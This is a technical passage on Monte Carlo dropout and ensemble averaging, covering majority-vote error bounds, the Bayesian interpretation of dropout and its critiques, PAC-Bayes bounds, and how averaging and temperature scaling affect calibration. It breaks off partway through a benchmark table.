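When all the masks make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing, and both newer bounds are worse than the factor-two bound. When the mistakes are evenly spread, voting removes all of them, but only the C-bound falls to zero. Masegosa and colleagues prove that the C-bound is never above the second-order bound. Germain and colleagues prove that it is below the factor-two bound exactly when d is greater than e, and that in this range no better bound can be derived from e and d alone.

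Germain and colleagues show that if n voters each have error rate e and their errors are uncorrelated across inputs, the vote's error rate is at most 1/(n(1 − 2e)²). For 1,000 such voters, each wrong 40% of the time, the bound is 2.5%. Independent dropout masks are not enough for this bound to hold, because all masked networks share one set of trained weights, so a hard input tends to be hard for most of them. The covariance between the errors of two random masks equals the variance across inputs of w, the fraction of masks that misclassify an input, and drawing more masks does not reduce it.

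#### How the bounds perform on data

Having to estimate e and d from limited data can cancel the advantage of a tighter formula. Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on 16 datasets using random forests of 100 decision trees, each trained on a random resampling of the data. The factor-two bound was the tightest in most cases, and the second-order bound was the tightest on five datasets. Estimating the tandem loss of two trees requires examples that neither tree saw in training, and there are fewer of these than examples that one tree did not see. The C-bound also has the estimated quantities in its denominator, which makes it impractical to estimate and optimise, according to *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021).

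The second-order bound was much better for choosing how to weight the trees' votes. Minimising the factor-two bound put all the weight on a few of the best trees and considerably raised the test error on every dataset, whereas minimising the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees without this increase in error. This is good evidence that a bound must account for shared errors to guide the design of an ensemble.

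Germain and colleagues computed the C-bound on test data for ensembles from AdaBoost, an algorithm that trains simple classifiers one after another. The vote's error rate rose almost linearly with the C-bound, but had no clear relation to the members' average error rate or to their disagreement alone. The vote almost always had a lower error rate than the average member.

### When a vote cannot hurt

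The bounds so far don't show whether a vote is more accurate than its average member. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that the vote is at least as accurate if the ensemble is *competent*, meaning that for every t from 0 to 1/2, inputs with w between t and 1/2 are at least as common as inputs with w between 1/2 and 1 − t.

If a fraction w of the masks misclassify an input, voting lowers the error rate on that input by w when the vote is right and raises it by 1 − w when the vote is wrong. Competence requires that, for every t, reductions of at least t are at least as common as increases of at least t. The average reduction over all inputs is then at least as large as the average increase.

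An ensemble can have high accuracy without being competent, because voting cannot lower the error on inputs that every mask already classifies correctly. In the earlier example, where every mask was right on half of the inputs and 45% were right on the others, voting raised the error by 0.45 on half of the inputs and lowered it on none. *When are ensembles really effective?* describes such ensembles as pathological and rare in practice, and reports that competence holds broadly. To check whether a particular dropout network is competent, one can count how many masks are wrong on each input of a labelled dataset.

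### What happens as one adds masks

For a convex loss, every additional mask helps in expectation. Classification error has no such guarantee, but Mattei and Garreau prove a weaker result for the average of K predictions (Theorem 9). Once K is large enough, every added mask lowers the expected error on an input if the exact average over all masks is right, and raises the expected error if the exact average gives the true class the lowest score of all the classes. The theorem does not specify how large K must be.

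For two classes, let the margin of one mask be the true class's probability minus the other's. The theorem then has three conditions:

- The masks are independent draws from the same distribution.
- A single mask has some chance of contradicting the exact average.
- The margin either has a continuous distribution, or takes values on an evenly spaced grid and has some chance of being exactly zero.

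The two-class result should also hold for ordinary dropout, even though ordinary dropout seems to fail the last condition because a network with finitely many masks has finitely many possible margins. The proof for the continuous case relies on a theorem by Petrov that only requires the values not to lie on an evenly spaced grid, and the margins of a real network are almost certainly irregular enough for that.

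With more than two classes, the conditions are much stricter. The differences between the true class's score and the other scores must have a probability density that is positive everywhere. Logits with continuous noise can satisfy this, but probabilities cannot, since their differences always lie between −1 and 1. The proof also needs the smallest average margin to be large enough relative to the others, but the theorem and its supporting lemma give different inequalities for this condition. The theorem also does not cover an input on which the true class comes, for example, second out of ten on average.

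#### Condorcet's problem with even numbers

The requirement about exact ties comes from a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 while studying juries. Suppose each juror is independently right with probability 0.6, and a tied vote counts as an error. A majority vote is then right 36% of the time with two jurors, 65% with three, 48% with four and 68% with five. Accuracy rises as odd-sized juries get larger, but adding one juror to an odd-sized jury lowers it, because a tie becomes possible.

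If a coin toss settles ties, adding a juror no longer lowers accuracy, but every second juror still adds nothing. Two jurors are right 60% of the time, the same as one, and four are right 65% of the time, the same as three. Mattei and Garreau show that allowing jurors to abstain solves this problem. Ties can then occur with both odd and even numbers of jurors, and the error eventually falls with every added juror.

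Majority voting over masks on a two-class problem should therefore use an odd number of masks. Averaging probabilities avoids ties because the average is almost never exactly one half.

#### Accuracy on skin lesions

Mattei and Garreau's melanoma experiment illustrates both halves of the theorem. Overall accuracy had no steady pattern as K grew, but they found one when they split the test images by whether an average over very many masks classifies them correctly. Accuracy rose with K on the images that this average gets right and fell with K on the rest.

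The two groups are defined so that averaging over a very large number of masks classifies every image in the first group correctly and every image in the second incorrectly, which fixes the end points of the two curves. The theorem implies that accuracy should eventually move towards these end points without reversing, and the experimental results are consistent with this.

Averaging raises accuracy on the first group of images and lowers it on the second. Overall accuracy weights these changes by the size of each group, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the first group contains 80% of images, and single masks are right 95% of the time on that group and 25% of the time on the other. A random mask then has an accuracy of 81%. If the average over all masks gets every image in the first group right and every image in the second wrong, its accuracy is 80%.

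### Smooth losses that are not convex

Some smooth losses are convex for good predictions and concave for bad ones. For these, Mattei and Garreau's Theorem 5 gives a result like the one for classification error. In one dimension, the expected loss of an average of K independent predictions is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\bar p_K)\bigr] \approx L(\bar p) + \frac{L''(\bar p)\,V}{2K},$$

where p̄ is the exact average, V is the mask variance and L″ is the second derivative of the loss. The last term shrinks towards zero as K grows. If the loss is convex at p̄, this term is positive, so the expected loss eventually falls with every added mask. If the loss is concave there, the term is negative and the expected loss eventually rises. The theorem requires independent predictions that are not all identical and have five finite moments, and a loss with continuous, bounded derivatives up to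 the fifth order.

The *spherical score* is one such loss. With two classes, and with the sign chosen so that lower is better, it equals

$$-\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}},$$

where p is the probability of the true class. Like cross-entropy and the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. Unlike them, it is convex only where p is above 0.36. In the three-mask example, the masks have a mean spherical loss of −0.484, while their average prediction has −0.463, which is worse. Averaging can therefore do harm even under a respectable measure of probabilities.

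Mattei and Garreau also tested Theorem 5 on human guesses. About 450 people had predicted the audience scores, out of 100, of unreleased films. They averaged K randomly chosen guesses and evaluated the average using squared error and two losses that level off for large errors. They set these two losses to be convex when a guess is within 10 points of the true score and concave beyond that.

Squared error fell with K for every film shown. The other two losses fell for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's average was less than 10 points off, and rose for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where it was further off. For a film about the Smurfs, where the average was about 14 points off, they fell and then rose. This is consistent with the theorem, which only applies once K is large enough.

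### Image quality

Averaging can also improve the loss that a network was trained on without improving the final output. A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the *score*, the direction of change that would make the noisy image more probable. Training minimises the squared error of this estimate, so averaging the scores of several networks gives an error no higher than the mean of their individual errors.

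*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether averaging also produces better images. It measures quality mainly by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID indicates better quality.

| Separately trained networks | FID, mean of the single networks | FID, averaged scores | FID, best single network |
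|---|---|---|---|
| Five, on CIFAR-10 | 4.79 | 4.98 | 4.65 |
| Four, on photographs of faces | 24.20 | 23.44 | 21.7 |

On CIFAR-10, averaging slightly lowered the training loss, from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but made the images slightly worse. On the faces, it gave a small improvement, but the four networks varied so much in quality that this is weak evidence of a benefit. Picking one of the four networks at random for each image, without averaging, gave the best FID, 20.36.

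Jensen's inequality does not apply to FID because FID compares whole collections of images instead of averaging separate losses, and because each image depends on the scores through a long chain of steps. Razafindralambo and colleagues found that small random changes to the scores made FID vary erratically. When they averaged pairs of networks at different stages of training, FID improved while the networks were still weak and worsened once they were better, although averaging lowered the training loss throughout.

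Monte Carlo dropout did worse than separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, its best FID with up to 20 masks was 5.85, compared with 4.83 with dropout off, and the training loss rose by 0.0002. This increase does not contradict Jensen's inequality, which compares the average with single masked networks rather than with the dropout-off pass. The increase is also smaller than the spread of 0.0005 in the paper's other measurements of that loss. The drop in image quality is much clearer, because FID rose by 1.02 but differed by only about 0.08 between separately trained networks.

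## Does reading dropout as Bayesian inference give a stronger guarantee?

Exact Bayesian averaging has a stronger guarantee than Jensen's inequality provides. If its assumptions are right, no other prediction, including the dropout-off pass, has a lower expected log loss. Gal and Ghahramani derived the mask average as an approximation to Bayesian averaging, but the guarantee does not apply to the approximation.

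### What exact averaging would guarantee

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible weights of a network before any training data arrive. Multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that this setting gives to the training labels, and rescaling, produces the *posterior*. The *posterior predictive* is the average of all the networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

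$$p^*(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\; p(w \mid \text{data})\; dw.$$

Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, equally likely in advance. If the training labels are three times as probable under the first setting as under the second, the posterior probabilities of the settings are 3/4 and 1/4. If the probability of class A for a new input is 0.9 under the first setting and 0.3 under the second, its posterior predictive probability is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.75.

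If the prior and the model are right, class A really does have a 75% chance, given everything known. Reporting 0.75 then has an expected cross-entropy of 0.56, while reporting the more probable network's 0.9 has 0.65. In general, the expected log loss of any reported distribution r is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log r_y] = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, r),$$

where H(p*) is the expected log loss of reporting p* itself. The divergence is positive unless r equals p*, so every other prediction does worse in expectation.

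The Bayesian guarantee covers more alternative predictors than Jensen's inequality does, but under much stricter conditions. It holds in expectation, assuming that the true weights were drawn from the prior and that a network with those weights generated the labels, neither of which Jensen's inequality requires.

### Gal and Ghahramani's derivation

Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. *Variational inference* replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, and Gal and Ghahramani take the distributions that dropout masks produce as this family. Gal and Ghahramani give the derivation for neural networks in these steps:

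1. Put a Gaussian prior with mean zero on every weight, and use the softmax probabilities as the model of the labels.
2. Approximate the posterior by q, the distribution of the masked weights M·diag(z). The matrices M are the only thing to fit, because the keep probability p is fixed.
3. Choose M to minimise KL(q ‖ posterior). This divergence contains the posterior, which is unknown, but it differs only by a constant from

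$$F(M) = -\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(\text{labels} \mid w)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

4. Estimate the first term of F with one random mask per training example, which gives the ordinary dropout training loss.
5. Approximate the second term by (p/2)‖M‖², where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This is *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights.
6. To predict, put q in place of the posterior in the posterior predictive, and estimate the integral with K random masks. The result is the mask average.

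Training with dropout and a suitable amount of weight decay is therefore variational inference, with no change to the code. The constant in step 3 is the *evidence*, the log-probability of the training labels under the prior and model. Since the divergence from the posterior cannot be negative, −F is a lower bound on the evidence. This bound is on the probability of the training labels, so it does not bound the loss on new data.

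The approximation also loses the optimality of the exact average. By the formula above, expected log loss exceeds the minimum by KL(p* ‖ mask average) for the mask average and by KL(p* ‖ dropout-off pass) for the dropout-off pass. The one with the smaller divergence has the lower loss, and the derivation does not show that this is the mask average. On MNIST, as described earlier, the dropout-off pass had the lower cross-entropy.

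### One weight and more and more data

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, which is why *Concrete Dropout* calls uncertainty about the right model "reducible uncertainty". *Pushing the bounds of dropout* cites Osband (2016) for the objection that the dropout distribution does not narrow in this way.

The problem appears in a model with one weight, w, which has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each observation is y = w + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. After N observations with mean ȳ, the exact posterior has mean Nȳ/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1).

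Under dropout, the weight is either 0 or a value m. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, solves the variational problem for linear models. With one weight, the solution is m = Nȳ/(N + 1) for every keep probability. The variance of the dropout distribution is p(1 − p)m², which approaches p(1 − p)ȳ² rather than zero as N grows. The table uses ȳ = 2 and p = 0.5.

| Observations | Exact posterior, mean | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Dropout, mean | Dropout, standard deviation |
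|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9,999 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dropout distribution gets wider here as the data grow, because the prior pulls m towards zero less. Half of the probability stays on w = 0 even after the data have ruled out that value.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If the training objective is the mean loss per example plus a fixed penalty, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the lemma "somewhat contrived". It does not apply exactly to Gal and Ghahramani's objective, in which the penalty per example shrinks as N grows, but the table shows that this shrinking does not solve the problem. The paper studies programs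 that learn by trial and error, which need to know when they have tried an action often enough.

The fault can affect prediction a lot or very little. The log loss of a numerical prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability density it gives to the outcome. Suppose the true weight is 2 and the data are unlimited. The exact posterior predictive then has an expected log loss of 1.42, the lowest possible. A single random mask has 2.42 on average. Averaging over masks lowers this to 1.76, which is better than the 1.92 from a pass with dropout off, but both are still far above the minimum.

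If the model instead has 100 identical inputs, each with its own weight and mask, dropout training brings the mean prediction to 1.98, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across masks. The dropout-off pass is then about 0.0002 above the minimum and the mask average about 0.0006, so their order reverses. The spread falls because the model has more units to drop, and more data would not reduce it.

#### Learning the dropout rate

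One reply is to fit the keep probability along with the weights. The difficulty is that a mask jumps between 0 and 1, so training cannot follow a gradient through it. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the mask with a smooth random number between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde z = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Bigl[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Bigr]\right),$$

where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1 and t is a temperature. When t is small, z̃ is close to 1 with probability about p and close to 0 otherwise, but it changes smoothly with p, so gradient descent can adjust p.

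For linear models, *Deep Insights* proves that the best dropout rate tends to zero as the data grow. The distribution therefore narrows to a point, but it can do so far too fast. In the one-weight model, the chapter's objective is lowest when log(p/(1 − p)) equals N²ȳ²/(2(N + 1)). With ȳ = 2 and nine observations, the drop rate falls below one in ten million, and the standard deviation is 0.0005 when it should be 0.32. Osband and colleagues make the related criticism that Concrete Dropout's approximation improves with more data, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it is from exact inference.

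In large networks, model size has the opposite effect, because the variational objective contains a term that favours drop rates near one half, and its weight grows with the number of units. *Deep Insights* also reports that in networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the objective −F and the test log-likelihood usually rose and fell together as the drop rate changed. But when the model assumed noisier data, a drop rate of 50% gave a better value of −F than no dropout and a worse test log-likelihood.

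*Pushing the bounds of dropout* responds to Osband's objection differently, by giving up the posterior. It makes the random masks part of the model and treats only the matrices M as unknown. Choosing the most probable M then leads to the same training loss, and there is no longer any reason for the masks' spread to shrink. This removes the objection, but also the claim that the spread measures what the network has yet to learn.

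### Infinite divergences and improper priors

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identifies two mathematical faults in the Bayesian reading, only one of which affects ordinary dropout.

The other concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by Gaussian noise. Its Bayesian version uses a prior proportional to 1/|w|, chosen so that only the noise restrains the weights. This prior is *improper*, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and part of that infinity lies around w = 0. Data can remove that part only by making weights near zero impossible, which never happens in standard networks, so the posterior's total probability is infinite too. Cutting the prior off at very small and very large values does not help. In an example with one weight and one observation, Hron and colleagues show that the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive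 number or infinity, depending on how the cut-offs are widened. They conclude that Gaussian dropout works as a penalty on the weights and not as Bayesian inference. Ordinary dropout does not have this problem, because Gal and Ghahramani's prior is Gaussian.

Ordinary dropout causes a problem in step 3 of the derivation. The mask distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, and a Gaussian prior assigns zero probability to any such set. The divergence between the two distributions is therefore undefined, or infinite by the usual convention, for every choice of M, so there is nothing to minimise.

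Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian of width s. The divergence then contains a term in −log s, which goes to infinity as s goes to zero but does not depend on M. With a width of 10⁻³³, log s is only −76, and a computer rounds the added noise away. In his thesis, Gal instead restricts both distributions to a finite grid of values. Hron and colleagues prove that, after subtracting a constant that does not depend on M, both methods lead in the limit to the average of log(q/p) under q, where p here is the prior density. They call this the *quasi-KL divergence*.

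The repair justifies the training procedure because it leaves the gradients unchanged, but it does not restore the bound on the evidence. The value of the objective therefore no longer measures how good the approximation is. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why practitioners have to choose the prior's settings by testing them on held-out data.

### The shape of the mask distribution

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to where dropout's approximate posterior places probability. With two weights, as in the two-unit network from the start, the four masks always produce weight settings at the corners of a rectangle with one corner at the origin. Training can stretch the rectangle but cannot move it away from the origin or turn it into another shape. Gal and Ghahramani present the distribution's many separate peaks as a sign of its richness.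 Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that these peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one, so they carry no information about the data.

They demonstrate this on a curve built from ten weighted bumps, with weights drawn at random. The model has the right form and the noise level is known, so the exact posterior is available. Dropout produces 1,024 possible curves, none of which is the true one, so the mask distribution gives the true weights zero probability. The divergence from the exact posterior to the mask distribution is infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

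This shows that the mask distribution is not an accurate posterior, but it is much weaker evidence against using its average to predict. Any finite collection of networks gives zero probability to the exact true weights, and so does a single trained network. Log loss depends on the predictions, and an average of wrong curves can still be close to the right one, as the model with 100 inputs shows.

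Le Folgoc and colleagues also suggest reading dropout as a crude approximation to a different Bayesian model, one whose prior switches weights on and off at random. A proper analysis of that model would use the data to infer which weights are likely to be on, whereas dropout keeps drawing the switches from the prior.

### A bound that does not need a correct model

*PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct") bounds limit the expected test loss of a randomly drawn member, even if the prior and model are wrong. The limit is the member's expected training loss plus a complexity term. The prior only has to be fixed before seeing the data.

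McAllester published a version for dropout in 2013. It draws a random mask and also adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every surviving weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, all choices of M satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}[L(w)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{2\lambda}}\left(\mathbb{E}_{w}[\hat L(w)] + \frac{\lambda L_{\max}}{N}\Bigl[\frac{p}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2 + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr]\right).$$

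- 𝔼_w is the average over the random masks and noise.
- L(w) is the expected loss on new data of the network with weights w, and L̂(w) is its mean loss on the training set.
- N is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from the same distribution as the new data.
- L_max is the largest possible loss, and no loss may be negative.
- p is the keep probability and ‖M‖² the sum of the squared weights before masking.
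- λ is any number above 1/2, chosen in advance. A larger λ reduces the factor in front but increases the complexity term.

The term (p/2)‖M‖² is the divergence between the distribution of the noisy masked weights and a prior of the same form with M set to zero. It equals the weight decay in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, but here it is exact and finite because the prior also masks weights and the noise has nonzero variance.

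The left side is the average member loss, so Jensen's inequality passes the bound on to the average prediction for any convex loss:

$$\text{test loss of the average} \;\le\; \text{average member test loss} \;\le\; \text{PAC-Bayes bound}.$$

The bound does not extend to the dropout-off pass, for which Jensen's inequality gives no general limit. It also does not apply directly to cross-entropy, which has no maximum. Mixing every prediction with a small uniform probability would bound the loss and keep it convex, whereas capping the loss would bound it but make it non-convex.

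The halved Brier score with two classes is convex and never exceeds 1. Suppose we use this score with N = 60,000, an average training score of 0.02, p = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and λ = 2. If the squared weights sum to 2,000, the average prediction has an expected test score of at most 0.049. If they sum to 200,000, the bound is 2.2, which is useless because it is above the maximum possible score. Large networks easily reach that sum, so the bound is more useful for explaining why training masked networks well should help than for guaranteeing a particular network's test score.

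### When every model is wrong

The Bayesian posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes-type quantity, the average of the members' cross-entropies on the training set plus KL(q ‖ prior)/N. As N grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the average member loss, which is lowest when all the probability is on the best single member. This loses nothing if one member is exactly right. Masegosa showed in *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2020) that if no member is right, an average of several can be better than the best one, but the posterior still concentrates on the best one.

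For example, suppose class A occurs half the time, but the only available models give it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.15. Their expected cross-entropies are 1.20 and 1.03. After 100 observations, the posterior odds in favour of the second model are typically tens of millions to one, so the posterior predictive probability of A is 0.15. A mixture with 47% of its weight on the first model would predict 0.5 and have a cross-entropy of 0.69.

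Masegosa's remedy is to minimise a tighter bound. As shown earlier, averaging probabilities lowers the cross-entropy by at least half the variance of the true class's probability. Subtracting this from the average member loss gives

$$\text{loss of the average} \;\le\; \text{average member loss} - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_w(p_y)\bigr],$$

where the expectation is over new data. A distribution that minimises the right side gains something from disagreement, so it may keep members that are individually worse. In the example, it puts 19% of the weight on the first model and predicts 0.29, which has a cross-entropy of 0.79. That is not the best mixture, because the bound is not exact, but it is much better than the posterior's 1.03.

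*Evaluating model ensembles*, a short note on Masegosa's work, explains that the two methods also score predictions differently. Full Bayesian evaluation uses the probability that the ensemble gives to all the labels together. Suppose one member gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true labels of two inputs, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the labels are scored separately, the ensemble average gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total cross-entropy of 1.39. If they are scored together, each member gives the pair a probability of 0.09, so the loss is 2.41. Masegosa's variance term favors such an ensemble because it does well on separate predictions, which are what a test set normally measures.

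Dropout's distribution does not narrow as it should with more data, which rules it out as a posterior but can improve its predictions when the model is wrong. However, dropout training minimises the average loss of the individual masked networks and does not reward variance among them. Their disagreement comes from the drop rate, so it may not occur where a mixture would help.

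## Does averaging over masks make predicted probabilities more reliable?

Averaging over masks makes predictions less confident than those of single masked networks. This can improve calibration if the masked networks are overconfident, meaning they are right less often than their probabilities imply. If they are well calibrated or underconfident, averaging tends to make calibration worse, though fitting a temperature to the average can usually correct most of this.

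### Why averaging lowers confidence

For any set of masks, the confidence of the average (its highest class probability) is at most the mean confidence of the members:

$$\max_k \mathbb{E}_m[p_{m,k}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_m\bigl[\max_k p_{m,k}\bigr].$$

To prove this, let k\* be the class with the highest average probability. For each mask m, p_{m,k\*} is at most the probability of that mask's top class, which is the mask's confidence. Averaging both sides over the masks gives the inequality. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses the same argument for ensembles of separately trained networks.

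The two sides are equal only if every mask gives k\* the highest probability or ties it for the highest. In the two-unit network, the four masks have confidences of 0.95, 0.99, 0.73 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.85, while the mask average has a confidence of 0.74. The whole difference comes from the third mask, which gives class B a probability of 0.73 and so adds only 0.27 to the total for class A.

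The inequality does not apply to the dropout-off pass, which can be less confident than the mask average. Suppose the difference between two logits is the output of the earlier rectified linear unit with inputs 1 and −1. That output is 0 with dropout off but 2 under a quarter of the masks. The dropout-off pass gives both classes a probability of 0.50, while the mask average gives one of them 0.60.

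### Calibrated masks can have an underconfident average

Wu and Gales show that if the members and their average are all calibrated, meaning that each one's mean confidence on a dataset equals its accuracy, the average cannot be more accurate than the members' mean accuracy. This is because the average's mean confidence cannot exceed the members' mean confidence. So if calibrated members form an average that is more accurate than their mean, the average must be underconfident.

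The averaged prediction can be underconfident even when averaging doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose a problem has two equally common classes, and two masks each leave a different unit on. Each unit indicates the right class 80% of the time, and the units' mistakes are independent given the true class. Each masked network gives a probability of 0.8 to the class its unit indicates, so both networks are perfectly calibrated.

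The two units agree on 68% of inputs. On those inputs, their average probability is still 0.8, but the shared answer is right 94% of the time because two independent signals are stronger evidence than one. On the other 32%, the units disagree and the average is 0.5, which is correct.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Cross-entropy | Brier score (halved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
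| One masked network | 80% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Mask average | 80% | 0.70 | 9.6% | 0.43 | 0.131 |
| Mask average, temperature 0.5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.37 | 0.118 |

Averaging lowers both convex losses, as Jensen's inequality requires, but raises the ECE from zero to 9.6%. Splitting the Brier score into two parts shows how this is possible. The first part is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the probabilities were corrected. Averaging raises the first part from 0 to 0.014 but lowers the second from 0.160 to 0.118. Jensen's inequality applies only to the sum. ECE measures a difference like the one in the first part, so it does not reflect the improvement in the second.

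Averaging helps if the individual networks are overconfident. If two networks each assign a probability of 0.94 to their predictions but are right only 80% of the time, each has an ECE of 14%. Their average gives 0.94 where they agree and 0.5 where they disagree. Both probabilities match the accuracy on those inputs, so the average has an ECE of zero.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, give an exact formula for this effect with two classes. If a forecaster's reported probability p is correct, the expected value of half the Brier score is p(1 − p). They subtract this expected value from the actual halved score and take the mean over the data. The result is zero for a calibrated predictor, positive for a typical overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. Averaging over masks lowers this measure below the members' mean by twice the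 mean mask variance. Half of the drop comes from a lower halved Brier score and half from a higher p(1 − p), which rises because the function is concave. In the example, the mean mask variance is 0.029, so the measure falls from 0 to −0.058.

### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

The clearest tests of this theory used separately trained networks. Rahaman and Thiery trained residual networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and applied temperature scaling at different stages.

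| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average of unscaled networks, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The unscaled networks were overconfident, and averaging reduced their ECE. After temperature scaling they were close to calibrated, and averaging raised their ECE sixfold. The confidence inequality explains part of this increase. A predictor's ECE is never smaller than the difference between its accuracy and its mean confidence, so the scaled networks had a mean confidence of at most 72.9%. Their average could not have a higher mean confidence than that, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so its ECE was at least 5.5%. The rest of the increase reflects how much the networks disagreed.

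Fitting the temperature after averaging avoids the problem. Since an average of probabilities has no logits to divide by T, one raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best T for the average was below 1 in all their experiments, which made the predictions more confident. Applying one shared temperature to every member before averaging worked about as well when they fitted it to the averaged predictions. This left the individual networks slightly overconfident, and averaging removed most of that overconfidence.

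Adding members to an uncorrected average can steadily worsen its calibration. On networks trained with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Rahaman and Thiery measured an ECE of 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of fifteen. The Brier score improved, from 0.464 to 0.440 to 0.432. About three quarters of each change occurred between one network and four, roughly as the factor 1 − 1/K predicts for the Brier score.

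In tests of three types of network on CIFAR-100 (LeNet, DenseNet and a residual network), Wu and Gales also found that the best temperature was consistently lower for the average than for the members. But whether they scaled before or after averaging mattered less when they chose each member's temperature to minimise the average's ECE. With LeNet, the ECE was 3.2% when they scaled before averaging and 2.2% when they scaled afterwards. With the residual network and two sizes of DenseNet, all more accurate than LeNet, the order changed the ECE by at most 0.25 percentage points.

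Tuning for ECE alone can raise cross-entropy. In their experiments, temperature scaling the average for a 100-layer DenseNet reduced its ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised its cross-entropy from 0.670 to 0.685. They had chosen the temperature by its ECE on held-out images. Choosing it by cross-entropy, as Rahaman and Thiery did, guards against this.

### Calibration of dropout averages

Rahaman and Thiery also tested Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained the networks with *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. Averaging raised the ECE from 6.6% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9% to 9.1% on CIFAR-100. The baseline was the mean ECE of twenty individual members, not the ECE with dropout off, and Rahaman and Thiery do not mention temperature scaling for these results. The results confirm that averaging can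 harm calibration, but they do not show whether one should switch dropout off.

In the doctoral thesis *Monte Carlo Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi (2024) compared a single pass with dropout off to the average of 100 passes with random masks. The comparison covered four image datasets, with a smaller and a larger convolutional network for each. The masks acted on the input to the first of three fully connected layers, with a drop rate of 50% and additional Gaussian noise. The thesis mentions no temperature scaling for either predictor. The table gives the results for the larger networks.

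| Dataset | Accuracy, dropout off | Confidence, dropout off | Confidence, mask average | ECE, dropout off | ECE, mask average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 86.4% | 70.6% | 2.1% | 15.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.6% | 85.2% | 71.6% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| German traffic signs | 93.4% | 97.2% | 90.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Averaging changed the accuracy of these networks by at most half a percentage point, so almost all of the increase in ECE came from lower confidence. On traffic signs, the dropout-off pass was overconfident by 3.8 points and the mask average was underconfident by 3.1, so the ECE stayed nearly the same. With the smaller networks, averaging raised the ECE on all four datasets. One of these networks was overconfident on CIFAR-10 by almost seven points, but averaging made it so underconfident that its ECE rose from 7.0% to 18.5%.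 Its accuracy also fell, from 83.1% to 78.0%.

These effects are large, but they come from strong noise in heavily regularised networks. Njieutcheu Tassi also trained networks with much less dropout and no random changes to the training images, which made them more confident. For these networks, the mask average had an ECE of only 1.5% on Fashion-MNIST. The thesis gives no dropout-off figure for them, so it is unclear whether averaging improved their calibration.

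#### The VOLTA benchmark

More recent evidence looks better for dropout at first. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, compared ten methods of estimating uncertainty with their own classifier, which measures how close an image's features are to a learned reference point for each class. Their CIFAR-10 results are means over three training runs:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
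|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 87.2% | 1.9% | 0.421 | 0.201 |
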